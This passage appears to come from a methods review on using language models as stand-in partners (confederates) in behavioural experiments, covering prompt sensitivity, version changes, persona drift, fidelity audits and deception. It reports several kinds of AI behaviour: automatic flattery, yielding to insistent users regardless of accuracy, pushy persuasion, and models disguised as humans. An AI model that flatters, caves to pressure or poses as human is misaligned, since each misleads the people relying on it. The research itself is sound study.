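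Part of the sensitivity to prompt wording in earlier studies came from the scoring. Many tests look for an answer in a fixed format, or compare the probabilities a model gives to the option letters, so a correct answer in unexpected words can count as wrong. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried 12 prompts on seven models and scored most of the tests both conventionally and by having another language model judge whether each answer had the correct meaning. On one science test, the accuracy of Google's small Gemma 2 model had a standard deviation across the prompts of 0.28 with conventional scoring and 0.005 with the language-model judge.

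Human judges largely agreed with the language model's verdicts, but their ratings also show that individual answers can vary from prompt to prompt even when the average is stable. In a sample of questions from all six tests, their verdict was the same under all 12 prompts for 73% of questions. For the other 27%, the answer was right under some prompts and wrong under others.

Newer models can answer hard questions almost equally well under different prompts. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test with no system prompt, with an expert persona and with a strict answer format. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, accuracy was equivalent across the three to within two percentage points. However, both models had close to perfect scores, which left little room for a prompt to make a difference.

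These findings are reassuring for a researcher who needs the partner to know the right answer, but less so about how the partner talks. Two replies that a judge would mark as equivalent can differ in warmth, confidence and length, and participants respond to all three. The results of an experiment on trust or persuasion may depend on these differences, even though better scoring removes them.

### The model and its version

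In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) directly estimate how much variation comes from the model, the prompt and chance. They asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, giving each model ten versions of the prompt 100 times each, for 12,000 replies in total. They counted the ideas and used an automated system to score their originality.

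| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Particular combination of model and prompt | 12% | 11% |
| Repeating the same prompt with the same model | 11% | 34% |

Only the last row shows conversation-level variation. A laboratory that used one model and one prompt would have seen only that variation and missed the rest, which made up 89% of the total for originality and 66% for the number of ideas. The third row means that a prompt that brings out original ideas in one model may do less for another, so a system prompt that a researcher has tuned on one model may not work as well on its successor.

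The percentages would not apply to a typical experiment. The models ranged from a small one with 12 billion parameters to the strongest commercial systems of late 2025. Some prompts were minor rewordings, but others were deliberately different strategies, such as telling the model to be a highly creative person. Researchers choosing between sensible alternatives would face a narrower range, so the model and prompt would probably account for less of the variation. The task was also a single request, whereas chance differences can grow over a longer exchange.

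Researchers can easily change the model without noticing. Feuerriegel and colleagues point out that "ChatGPT" can refer to several models, each with several dated snapshots, and that Meta's Llama models come in very different sizes under the same version number. Companies have no obligation to announce changes to commercial models.

Even an announced change can fall in the middle of a study. The GPT-4o update that drew complaints about flattery reached ChatGPT on 25 April 2025, and OpenAI began to reverse it three days later. Suppose a researcher had people talk with GPT-4o in ChatGPT throughout late April and early May. Participants in the middle would have met a more flattering partner than those before and after, although the product's name and the researcher's instructions stayed the same. Using a dated snapshot of the model would have avoided the problem.

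Changes like this affect groups of participants who took part at the same time, rather than single conversations or everyone in the study. Researchers can look for them by comparing earlier and later transcripts if they know when each conversation took place. Abdurahman, Salkhordeh Ziabari and colleagues (2025), in *A Primer for Evaluating Large Language Models in Social-Science Research*, therefore ask for the date of use as well as the model's exact name.

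Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) warn in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* that commercial models can change in ways their version identifiers do not reveal. They also cite an attempt to reproduce 18 published software studies that had used OpenAI's models and shared their materials. Only five had materials complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results. Incomplete materials were the most common obstacle, and the figures do not show how many of the five failures were due to changes in the model.

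A company can also retire a snapshot, sometimes without notice. Other laboratories can then repeat the study only with a different model. If they get a different result, they cannot tell whether the original finding was wrong or depended on a partner that no longer exists.

### Longer conversations

Small differences add up over a conversation. Suppose each turn has a 5% chance of sending the conversation in a materially different direction, perhaps because the partner brings up a new argument or drops an old one. About 40% of ten-turn conversations would then diverge at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The figure would be 34% over the eight rounds of the quarrel experiment and 64% over 20 turns.

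The 5% figure is an illustration, and the calculation assumes that turns are independent. If divergences cluster in certain conversations, fewer than 40% of ten-turn conversations will be affected, but each affected conversation will contain more divergences on average.

Turns in a real conversation are unlikely to be independent, because a model's earlier replies are part of the input for its next one. Lee and Park (2026), in *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, gave 26 models decision problems in Korean about situations that students face. In one test, they fed a model's previous answer back to it and checked whether it changed its decision. The newer models changed their decisions 39% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 1% to 85% across models, so the choice of model strongly affects how consistent a partner will be.

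Early mistakes also tend to last. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested 15 models on tasks given either in one complete message or in pieces over several turns. Performance was 39% lower on average when the tasks came in pieces. The models' best attempts were only somewhat worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts was much wider. The models often made an assumption early, relied on it too heavily and did not recover when it was wrong.

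*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline in 17 models that answered clinical questions. Presenting the possible answers over several turns lowered performance by up to 30% on average, and by as much as 65% in some models. Models that had at first declined to choose an answer often adopted a later suggestion, about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. A confederate with this weakness would yield to an insistent participant whether or not the participant was right.

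Both studies measured accuracy, but a confederate often has no correct answer to give, so the percentages are a poor guide to how much its behaviour will vary. The more relevant finding is that the same model becomes less predictable when the same task extends over several turns.

A model can also lose its assigned character over a long conversation. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play characters such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, for more than 100 rounds. The models gradually stopped sounding like their characters, and their answers to a personality questionnaire came to resemble those of the same model with no character assigned. The decline was greater when the user wanted help with ordinary tasks, such as planning a trip, than when the user interviewed the character about itself. The conversations were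 well within the length the models could process, so a lack of room for the original instructions does not explain the decline.

Few experiments last 100 rounds, but drift can start much sooner. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, cite earlier research that found significant drift within eight rounds. One proposed explanation is that the system prompt loses influence as the conversation grows. In their own study, models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 played students with ADHD who told a friend about their day at school. Across 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each, every form of reminder they tried reduced the drift, but none eliminated it. They chose moderate and severe symptoms because earlier studies had found drift there, and left out mild symptoms and the models' default character, where drift was negligible. Their results show that recent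 models can still drift, but not how often a typical confederate would.

The topic matters too. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal activity of models over conversations of up to 15 turns, in which another model played the user. The models stayed close to their usual character as helpful assistants in conversations about coding and writing, but moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI.

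This finding is compatible with that of Luz de Araujo and colleagues, whose models drifted towards their default character, because in both studies the models moved away from where they started. Luz de Araujo and colleagues' models began with an assigned role, while the models in *The Assistant Axis* had no system prompt and began as ordinary assistants. The effect of topic is a concern for behavioural research, because a participant who discusses a painful family quarrel is having a conversation much more like therapy than like a coding session.

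Drift is partly an implementation-level source of variation. Luz de Araujo and colleagues observed it at temperature zero, so it does not depend on random draws, and a given model and prompt may drift in a similar way with most participants. If the partners in two conditions drift towards the same default, the conditions will become more alike as the conversations go on. Drift is also partly conversation-level, because how far a conversation drifts depends on what the participant talks about.

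### The participant's messages and the product around the model

Participants' own messages are a conversation-level source of variation. If the same person took part again, the software would draw new random numbers, but the person would probably write in a similar style and hold similar opinions. Some of the variation in the partner therefore reflects differences between participants. People who write at length give the model more to respond to, and people who push back may get more concessions.

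Participants' spelling may also affect the model's replies. Romanou and colleagues found that typos and similar errors usually hurt model performance more than paraphrases did. Researchers can proofread a system prompt, but nobody corrects the participants' messages, so careless typists might get slightly worse replies than careful ones. The evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, and the size of any effect in conversation is unknown.

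The product participants use to reach the model also affects its replies. Feuerriegel and colleagues explain that the same model can behave differently on a company's website and through its programming interface, which lets a researcher's software send messages directly to the model. The website may add the company's system prompt, safety filters and memory of past sessions. This system prompt applies to everyone in the study, so it is implementation-level, and the researcher may be unable to read it.

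The programming interface keeps no memory between sessions, but an account on the website may. If participants shared an account with memory turned on, one person's conversation could influence the next person's, and the conversations would no longer be independent. If participants used their personal accounts, each could have a partner already adapted to them by months of private chats.

Reply length varies both between models and within a single model. Researchers can set a maximum, but replies can still differ in length below it. In Haase and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 14 ideas per reply and Qwen 3 235B averaged 48 on the same ten prompts. The number also varied a good deal when a model received the same prompt again. A participant who has read three times as many arguments has received a different treatment, even if each argument is equally good.

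Longer replies usually take longer to arrive because the model generates tokens one after another, and a busy server can add to the delay. Participants may take a pause as a sign of thought or hesitation, especially if they believe the partner is human. If one condition's system prompt leads to longer replies, the two conditions may therefore differ in delay as well as in what the partner says.

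## Does the partner follow the researcher's instructions?

A language-model confederate can behave the same way in every conversation and still not follow its system prompt. Health researchers know this problem well because many of the treatments they test consist of talk, such as counselling to stop smoking. They use the term "treatment fidelity" for how closely the treatment delivered matches the treatment designed.

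According to *Focusing on fidelity* (Toomey, Hardeman and colleagues, 2020), the idea of treatment fidelity began in psychotherapy research in the 1970s and 1980s and at first covered only what the therapist did. In 2004 a working group of the US National Institutes of Health published a broader framework in *Enhancing treatment fidelity in health behavior change studies*. The framework also covers whether participants understood the treatment and used it in daily life.

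Counsellors may not follow the plan even when participants are randomly assigned to them. *Translating a walking intervention for health professional delivery within primary care* cites two studies of English stop-smoking services in which researchers compared the sessions with the plan. Advisers who met smokers face to face delivered 66% of the planned content, and those on a telephone line delivered 41%.

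The comparison group also matters. *Considerations of trial design and conduct in behavioral interventions* distinguishes treatment integrity (whether the treatment went as planned) from treatment differentiation (whether the conditions differ as the theory requires). Two counsellors could follow different manuals correctly and still say much the same things.

Many studies do not report checking whether staff or AI systems followed their instructions. *A new tool to assess treatment fidelity and evaluation of treatment fidelity* examined 342 articles on health behaviour from a ten-year period. Only 27% reported checking whether staff kept to the protocol, and 54% reported no such check, no treatment manual and no effort to maintain staff skills. *New Doc on the Block* reviewed 15 studies of AI systems that use motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their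 own reasons to change. Only six had formally assessed whether the system kept to the method's principles.

### An audit of a career-reflection agent

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) is the most detailed check of a chatbot against its own system prompt. It analyses conversations from a trial that Soh and colleagues ran twice, first with 165 students and then with a national online sample, 224 of whom finished. Over four days, participants, mostly in their twenties, chose a career goal, picked an obstacle and a way round it, planned three steps and imagined their future selves. The researchers randomly assigned some to do this in conversation with a GPT-4o agent and others to answer nearly the same questions in an online form.

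In the larger study, people who had talked with the agent ended up less committed to their career plans and more doubtful about them than people who had written alone. These differences were small, with standardised coefficients between 0.04 and 0.08. The agent group also scored higher on career flexibility and, a month later, was exploring a wider range of careers.

Students in the first study found the agent repetitive, so the researchers rewrote its system prompt before the second study. The first prompt described a "career reflection facilitator" and the second a "conversation partner". The model and the activities stayed the same.

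The transcripts contain 17,930 messages from conversations with 185 participants. Nepal and colleagues coded each of the agent's messages for nine behaviours, including praise, advice, challenge and asking for a decision. A message counted as a challenge only if the agent raised a doubt that the participant had not. They also coded what participants said about their plans and how certain the participants sounded.

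Two people first coded the same 200 turns independently. The researchers measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Ten of the twelve codes reached at least 0.65. The exceptions were challenge, at 0.34, and insight, at 0.54.

The researchers then tested four language models on turns where both human coders had agreed. One mid-priced model did well enough that they used it for ten of the codes. Three of the four models were poor at recognising challenges, with kappas from 0.20 to 0.39, but Claude Sonnet 5 reached 0.85, so they used it to code challenge and insight. Turns on which two people agree are probably easier to code, so these scores may overstate the models' accuracy. Both chosen models also coded all the transcripts, and they agreed fairly well on the ten shared codes.

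### Which instructions the agent followed

| Behaviour | First prompt | Result | Second prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short replies | Be concise | 24% of turns had at most two sentences | Use one or two sentences | 72% of turns had at most two sentences |
| Praise | Do not overdo it | 84% of turns | Do not validate everything automatically | 52% of turns |
| Challenge | Not mentioned | 1.1% of turns | Ask gently challenging questions | 1.2% of turns |
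| Advice | Offer suggestions | 20% of turns | Not mentioned | 8% of turns |
| Several questions at once | Ask only one at a time | 39% of turns | Not mentioned | 42% of turns |
| Scripted ending | Required | 97% of sessions | Required | 98% of sessions |

Nepal and colleagues conclude that the agent followed only instructions that a reader could check from the transcript, such as the limit on reply length. It did not follow instructions about manner, such as being gently challenging. It also failed to follow some checkable instructions. The first prompt told it to ask one question at a time, but it often asked several. The prompt also required at least 15 responses from the participant in each session. Only 7% of sessions reached that number, though this depended partly on the participant's patience.

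The result for praise is less clear-cut. The second prompt set no maximum, and an agent that praises people in half its turns is not, strictly speaking, validating everything they say. About 40% of the praise in the human-coded sample consisted of brief openings such as "Great". Without those, the agent praised participants in roughly a third of its turns. The better evidence is that the praise looks automatic, since it hardly depended on what the participant had said. It followed 48% to 57% of turns whether the person was exploring options, describing a problem, changing a plan or typing a few words, and rose to 67% only after a commitment.

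Firmer wording may have helped, as praise fell from 84% to 52% in the second study. However, that study's participants were also older and came from a different source, so the audit cannot separate the effect of the prompt from that of the participants.

The 1.2% challenge figure may be too low, because the test of Claude Sonnet 5 included very few clear challenges. The published agreement statistics imply that the two human coders disagreed about 7 of the 100 agent turns they both read, and that both saw a challenge in only a few. But even if every turn that either coder marked was a real challenge, the rate in their sample would be only about one in ten, so the agent did little of what the second prompt asked.

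Fidelity also declined within sessions. In the second study, 82% of replies kept to the length limit early on, but only 62% did after the fifteenth turn. This fits the persona drift that other researchers have found in longer conversations. The agent did worst in the planning activity, which required three steps with four details each, and it often combined several questions in one message during that activity.

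These averages hide large differences between participants. In the second study, the agent had the same system prompt for everyone, but it praised one person in 24% of its turns and another in 73%. It challenged 45% of participants at least once over the four days.

### Other checks on participant-facing chatbots

Early work on this question came from researchers who use the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person, the wizard, operates a system that participants believe is automatic. It lets designers study how people would react to a technology before anyone builds it. In *On LLM Wizards*, Fang, Bravo and colleagues (2024) gave the wizard's job to GPT-4. They first ran 131 conversations with another copy of GPT-4 as the participant. The wizard stayed polite and on topic but became more repetitive as the conversations went on.

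They then had 56 people without electric cars talk with a wizard called Jamie, whose instructions were to persuade them to get one. The participants rated the quality of the conversation at 4.42 out of 5. Two experts who read a sample of the transcripts were more critical, finding that Jamie was "politely pushy" with reluctant participants and did not suggest a compromise such as leasing. It also assumed that people could charge a car at home, and showed little sympathy when they said they could not afford one.

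The wizard was less repetitive with people than the simulated conversations had suggested, and its pushiness became evident only when real participants resisted. In one simulated conversation, the two models swapped roles, and the wizard began explaining why it could not afford a car. Fang and colleagues' automatic measures, which covered features such as toxicity and readability, did not detect the swap. The study is small and used one early model, but it shows that participants can enjoy a conversation in which the partner plays its part badly.

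A larger audit also found that users were satisfied even though the treatment was incomplete. In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, Viranda, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a GPT-4o voice agent for older adults and analysed 449 sessions with 80 people. They based each type of session on established treatments and listed the components the agent had to deliver. The agent delivered 91% to 92% of the required components in two types of session that mainly asked people about their mood or memory. In sessions meant to help people set goals, it delivered 59% for social life and 54% for physical health.

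The conversations remained coherent, so someone reading one without the checklist might not have noticed anything missing. The agent also departed from the protocol in about 10% of its turns. In the physical-health sessions, the rate rose from 3% at the start to 38% about two-thirds of the way through.

A language model did most of the coding here too. One person independently coded 12 further conversations, and agreement on the treatment components was moderate, with a wide margin of error. The percentages are therefore approximate, though the difference between types of session is large. Human delivery is often incomplete too. The percentages here are not obviously worse than the 41% and 66% for human stop-smoking advisers, although those studies used different checklists, so the comparison gives no reason to assume that a person would have done better.

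Researchers often use a manipulation check, in which they ask participants about the treatment. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), 193 people chatted for three minutes with one of eight chatbots with different personalities, then tried to identify the personality. They correctly identified the chatbot's attitude, such as whether it was optimistic or pessimistic, 88.6% of the time, but some combinations of traits were much harder to recognise. This evidence is more useful for a theory about how people perceive a personality than for one about what the chatbot says.

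Participants' perceptions can differ from what the transcripts show. Viranda and colleagues gave their agent a profile of each participant, and participants said the conversations felt tailored to their health, preferences and abilities. Yet the agent's replies were only 0.08 standard deviations closer in meaning to a person's own profile than to other people's profiles. The measure cannot detect every kind of tailoring, such as a slower pace, but a questionnaire alone would have suggested that the agent used the profiles much more than it seems to have.

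Some language-model confederates follow their instructions closely. *How emotional response styles of generative AI companions shape adaptive emotion regulation* (Wang, 2026) randomly assigned 380 adults in China to one of two chatbots after they recalled an upsetting event. Both chatbots ran on the same dated snapshot of GPT-5.5. One was told to label the person's emotion, suggest another way of seeing the event, help the person choose a step to take and emphasise that they could cope. The other was told to soothe the person, offer personal reassurance, stress that it would remain available and encourage them to return.

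Two coders who did not know the participants' results checked every transcript for these elements. Full fidelity was 95.3% for the first chatbot and 95.8% for the second. Both groups felt better by about the same amount after the chat, but the reassured group felt they needed the AI more and were worse at calming themselves in a later task without it. Wang repeated the analysis with only the high-fidelity transcripts and the results barely changed, so readers can be fairly confident that the two styles, as designed, produced the difference.

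The Wang study had several advantages over the career-reflection trial. The chats lasted only three turns, the model was newer, and a pilot study with 80 people had tested the prompts. The instructions also specified what to include in a reply. "Help the user choose one coping step" is much easier to follow, and to code, than "be gently challenging". The two studies differ in too many ways to show which advantage mattered most.

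### What poor fidelity does to a result

If the partner does not deliver the treatment, a null result is weak evidence against the theory. *Methods used to address fidelity of receipt in health intervention research* warns that researchers may discard an effective treatment because nobody delivered it properly, which some call a Type III error.

Suppose a researcher had used the two career prompts to test whether gentle challenges help people reflect. Only the second prompt asks for challenges, but the agent would have challenged participants in about 1% of its turns under either prompt. If the two groups had reflected equally well, the researcher might have concluded that challenges do not help, even though the experiment had hardly tested them.

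Partial delivery also makes real effects very hard to detect. If receiving a challenge improves an outcome by 0.4 standard deviations, and the agent challenges 60% of people under one prompt and 50% under the other, the groups will differ by only 0.04 standard deviations, all else being equal. By the usual standards for statistical power, a study needs about 100 people per condition to detect an effect of 0.4, and about 10,000 to detect one of 0.04.

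A positive result, by contrast, may come from something that entered the treatment without the researchers' knowledge, as Toomey and colleagues point out. This may have happened in the career-reflection trial, whose conditions were supposed to differ only in format, with the same topics in the same order. The form asked for each decision once, but the agent tended to ask again if the participant hesitated. The agent group's greater doubt may therefore be an effect of the repeated questions rather than of conversation itself.

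In the second study, participants answered 1,145 requests for a decision, and 15% of the answers did not give one. Some combined the options, and others said they did not know. The agent almost always repeated the request. Just over half of these exchanges then ended in a commitment, but participants expressed it less firmly than other commitments, by about half a point on a five-point scale.

People who received more requests ended the study with more doubt. For each additional standard deviation in the number of requests, doubt was 0.25 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.36), after adjustment for age, gender and doubt at the start. Of 32 such associations, only this one remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The association was weaker without the planning activity and was not significant in the smaller first study.

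The association is observational, because the researchers did not randomly assign the number of requests. The agent asked again when someone failed to choose, so indecisive people received more requests, and they may also have ended up more doubtful whatever the agent did. Adjusting for initial doubt helps but cannot capture all of a person's indecision. A similar association between praise and doubt proved misleading. People whom the agent praised more also reported more doubt, but they had been more doubtful from the start, and the association disappeared once Nepal and colleagues accounted for that.

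The agent was following its prompt when it made the requests, since the script for each activity required it to get a decision. If the requests did cause doubt, they did so partly because the agent followed its instructions, and following them closely would not have protected the participants. Repeated requests also cannot explain the agent group's lower commitment, which had no reliable link to any behaviour the researchers coded. A direct test would randomly assign people to an agent that keeps asking or to one that accepts "I don't know" the first time.

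## Which problems of human confederates does a language model remove, and which remain?

The career-reflection agent pressed people for decisions because its system prompt included an instruction to do so. Much of the trouble with human confederates came from things nobody had told them to do. Kuhlen and Brennan worried that confederates might be biased, disguised, too well informed or too tightly scripted. A language model reduces the problems of bias, knowledge and scripting without fully solving any of them, but it does little about disguise.

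### Bias

A human confederate who has sat through 80 sessions may be tired and may treat the last participant differently because of the earlier ones. A language model starts each conversation afresh if any memory feature is switched off. In a text chat, it also has no posture or tone of voice that could convey what the researcher expects.

The researcher's expectations can still enter through the system prompt. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people trust a warm adviser more than a neutral one. The prompt for the warm condition could be "Be warm, to increase trust," which includes the hypothesis. It could instead specify only behavior: "Use the participant's first name once in each reply. If they mention a feeling, acknowledge it before you answer. Do not comment on your own accuracy or honesty." The neutral condition would then use only the last sentence of that second prompt.

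The words "to increase trust" make the outcome a goal for the model, which can pursue it in many ways besides warmth. The model might mention its expertise, promise to keep the conversation private or agree with whatever the participant proposes. If trust then rises, the researcher cannot tell whether warmth raised it. A human confederate who knows the hypothesis creates the same problem. Several confederates may have different hunches that partly cancel out, but every model partner in the warm condition has the same biased sentence in its instructions. However, anyone who reads the prompt can find that sentence, while a confederate's tone of voice usually leaves no record.

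A goal in the prompt is not a problem if pursuing that goal is the treatment. In experiments on whether chatbots can talk people out of conspiracy theories, researchers tell the model to reduce the participant's belief because they want to know what a model can achieve when given that goal. The goal becomes a problem when a paper attributes the result to one particular behaviour.

Even a prompt that describes only behaviour may reveal the study's purpose. A model that is told to acknowledge feelings, and then asks the participant how much money to hand over, could infer that the study is about trust. There is no direct evidence that models playing confederates make such inferences or act on them. The nearest evidence concerns models that play participants. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) used models to estimate demand for products, and found that changing one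 detail of the prompt also shifted things the prompt had left unspecified. The resulting demand curves were implausible compared with those from an experiment with people. Similarly, instructing a confederate to acknowledge feelings might also make its replies longer or its advice more cautious.

Researchers can also build in their expectations by revising the prompt. They can pilot ten prompts in a few days, whereas trying ten versions of a human confederate would mean hiring and training ten people. Rewriting a prompt because the transcripts show a cold partner is like giving a confederate more training, but rewriting it because pilot participants did not trust the partner enough selects for the result the researchers expect.

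Suppose that reasonable prompts for a warm partner raise trust by 0.20 standard deviations on average, and that their true effects have a standard deviation of 0.10. The best of ten prompts would have an effect of about 0.35. A researcher who found that prompt in pilots and tested it on new participants would estimate its effect accurately but would greatly overstate the usual effect of warmth. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) therefore includes a reporting checklist item on whether researchers changed their prompts in response to interim outputs.

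### Disguise

A chat window hides the cues that might expose a human actor, but participants can still notice that the text reads like a machine wrote it. Their beliefs about their partner can change the result even if the partner behaves identically.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, recruited British and American adults who viewed the COVID-19 vaccine negatively and endorsed a conspiracy theory about the pandemic. Some had three rounds of debate with a partner the researchers described as an AI. Others had the same debate with a partner they believed was a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. Both groups debated Claude Sonnet 4 with the same prompt. A control group chatted with Claude about their experiences with the fire department.

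To disguise the model as a person, the researchers invented backstories, delayed the replies, added occasional spelling mistakes and ran the study only during office hours. A second copy of the model rewrote each reply in a more human style under both labels, so that the style would not differ between them.

| Condition | Average change in belief, in points out of 100 | Share who ended below the midpoint of the scale |
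|---|---|---|
| Control | +0.8 | Under 1% |
| Debate, partner labelled AI | −7.1 | 12% |
| Debate, partner labelled human | −12.9 | 18% |

Ballot and colleagues predicted that the AI label would work better, because people might feel less judged by a machine. Instead, the drop was 5.9 points larger with the human label (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 9.2). The difference between 12% and 18% was not significant. Participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral, which may explain the larger drop. But they gave these ratings after the debate, so some may have judged the partner neutral because it had persuaded them.

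The 5.9-point gap may be too high. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and the published statistics imply that 182 remained in the human-label group. They therefore removed about a third of that group, but they removed nobody from the AI-label group for doubting that their partner was an AI. They acknowledge that they may have kept the people who were easiest to influence. Including the 87 would reduce the gap to about 4 points if they had changed their beliefs as much as the AI-label group did, and to 1.7 points if they had not changed them at all. The excluded participants resembled the others in age, education and initial belief, but none of these measures how easily a person is persuaded.

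In an earlier study, *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), 955 people debated a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with GPT-4o for two rounds. The researchers labelled it an AI for some people and an "expert" for others, and varied whether it wrote in a human-like style. Neither the label nor the style significantly affected how much people changed their minds. In the "expert" group, 45% later described their partner in terms that clearly implied a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. More people dropped out of the "expert" group (47.5%) than the AI group (42.7%), but the result held when the researchers assumed that dropouts had not changed their minds.

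Ballot and colleagues suggest that the results differ because health matters more to people personally, and because the public had become warier of chatbots by the time of their study. The labels may also have contributed, since "expert" is vaguer than "journalist" and implies authority as well as humanity, as may the different models the studies used. Boissin and colleagues kept suspicious participants in their main analysis, but leaving them out did not change the result, so the handling of these participants is unlikely to be the only reason. Because the two studies differ in so many ways, a researcher cannot assume that the label will be harmless in a new study.

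In both studies, the system prompt did not include the label, so the model had the same instructions whatever participants believed. Few human confederates can work blind like this. But participants in Boissin and colleagues' AI group used about five fewer distinct words per person, so the model was responding to slightly different messages.

### When participants know it is an AI

Telling participants that their partner is an AI avoids the deception, but they still have ideas about what an AI is like. In medicine, a placebo effect is an improvement that comes from expecting a treatment to work. Researchers have looked for a similar effect by telling people that an AI is helping them when it is not.

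Studies have found that telling participants an AI is helping them raises their expectations more reliably than it changes anything else. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), participants solved word puzzles that an AI had supposedly chosen for them by analysing their webcam image. They rated their own performance more highly than people without the fake AI did, but made about as many errors. In *AI enhances our performance* (2023), people with a fake AI did better and responded faster, even when the researchers had told them to expect poor performance. A warning may therefore not cancel what participants already believe about AI.

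von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, gave 28 students an ordinary computer mouse and told them that in some rounds an AI would correct their movements. The students expected to do better in those rounds. Afterwards, neither their speed and accuracy nor their ratings of workload and usability differed between rounds. The study was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one.

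Pointing at targets has little in common with a conversation, but *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a confederate experiment. Its 162 participants each worked with one of six language models on three creative tasks. Beforehand, they saw a page that presented the model accurately, as a stronger one or as a weaker one, so someone using GPT-3.5 might believe it was GPT-5. Before using the model, participants who expected a stronger one rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 among those who expected a weaker one. Using the model narrowed this gap but did not close it.

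The description also changed how some people worked. When inventing funny phrases from sets of letters, those who expected a strong model sent more messages, wrote shorter ones, and gave final answers that were about twice as close to the model's own wording. This pattern was weak or absent in the other two tasks. The quality of the finished work depended on the real model, not the description.

Such beliefs are therefore more likely to affect a study that measures trust with a questionnaire than one that measures how well people perform. If the instructions call the partner "an advanced AI" in one condition and "a chatbot" in the other, the label also becomes part of the treatment. von Felten and colleagues cite work by Langer and others in which people judged the same system to be more complex and competent when the researchers called it "AI" instead of "computer".

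Participants who read the same wording can still form different beliefs about their partner, however. In transcripts from the original conspiracy-belief experiment, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, found participants who dismissed the chatbot as naive. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." The same reply can sound like expertise to one reader and corporate messaging to another, so Wardle and colleagues want researchers to ask participants what they think of the partner before and during the conversation.

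Such beliefs can also be changed deliberately. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, the stronger version of the treatment lowered participants' ratings of the model's persuasiveness by 0.31 standard deviations. It lowered their general trust in AI chatbots by only 0.10, so it mostly affected their view of the model they had just talked to.

### The dispute over deception

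Researchers disagree about whether to mislead participants about their partner at all. Experimental economists treat active deception as grounds for refusing to publish a study, while psychologists often accept it if the researchers explain the truth afterwards. *The AI behind the curtain* (Collins, 2026) sets out the economists' reasons. Participants who suspect deception behave differently, as in Asch's experiments, where those who saw through it conformed less. Participants who learn that one researcher deceived them may also distrust the next. Many online participants complete studies all day, so one team's deception can damage the data of teams that have never deceived anyone.

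In much of the deception that Collins describes, researchers wrote the answers themselves and presented them as the work of an AI, the reverse of what Ballot and colleagues did. Buçinca and colleagues showed participants advice about the ingredients of a meal from a fictitious AI because they wanted to control how often the advice was wrong and in what way. Rastogi and colleagues told participants that a model was 85% accurate, then gave them predictions that were right 58.3% of the time.

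Collins thinks language models weaken the excuse for inventing an AI, since a real one is now easy to obtain, but notes that researchers lose control over its errors. Language models also make the opposite deception much easier, because a model with a paragraph of instructions can now pose as a human partner, so there is no reason to expect less deception overall.

To limit the harm, Ballot and colleagues recruited only people who had agreed in advance to take part in deceptive studies, told everyone the truth at the end and let them withdraw their data. But these volunteers had been warned to expect a trick, which may be one reason so many doubted the human label. The researchers also instructed the model to admit that it was an AI if anyone asked. That seems right ethically, but it means that one direct question can reveal that the confederate is an AI, whereas a human confederate could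 lie about their role.

Whether deceiving participants is worthwhile depends on the study's claim. A researcher studying how people respond to an AI adviser gains nothing by hiding that the adviser is an AI. A researcher using a model to study how people treat each other needs participants to believe their partner is human, or needs separate evidence that this belief doesn't affect the behaviour being studied.

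### Knowledge

Brown and Dell's confederates knew the ice-pick story too well because they had heard it so many times. A language model does not build up this familiarity. Experimenters can also withhold information more strictly from a model than from a person. In Keysar's experiment, a program could have timed the confederate's question and sent the model nothing about the private recording.

The model's general knowledge is harder to withhold. A language model playing a fellow student who has never studied statistics was trained on a great deal of statistical writing. It can follow an instruction to act ignorant, but it must work out what a beginner would get wrong, and may produce an expert's idea of a beginner. A real novice who hears a bad explanation gets lost and asks for help. The model can often reconstruct the meaning and reply as though the explanation had been clear, so the participant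 has no reason to improve it. Kuhlen and Brennan thought confederates especially risky as listeners for this reason, and the risk seems at least as great with a language model. Nobody appears to have repeated the storytelling experiments with a language model as the listener, so this is a prediction from the human results.

Famous experiments pose a further difficulty, since their materials and findings are probably in the model's training data. A model that plays a group member in a version of Asch's study may reproduce what it has read about conformity. Writing new materials reduces this problem but doesn't remove the model's general knowledge of conformity.

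Sometimes the researcher supplies the extra knowledge. Before the debate, Ballot and colleagues gave the model each participant's description of the conspiracy theory and their rating of how strongly they believed it, which was the study's main outcome. This suits a study of what a well-informed persuader can do, but a stranger in an ordinary argument would have to find out how firmly the other person held the belief.

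### Scripts

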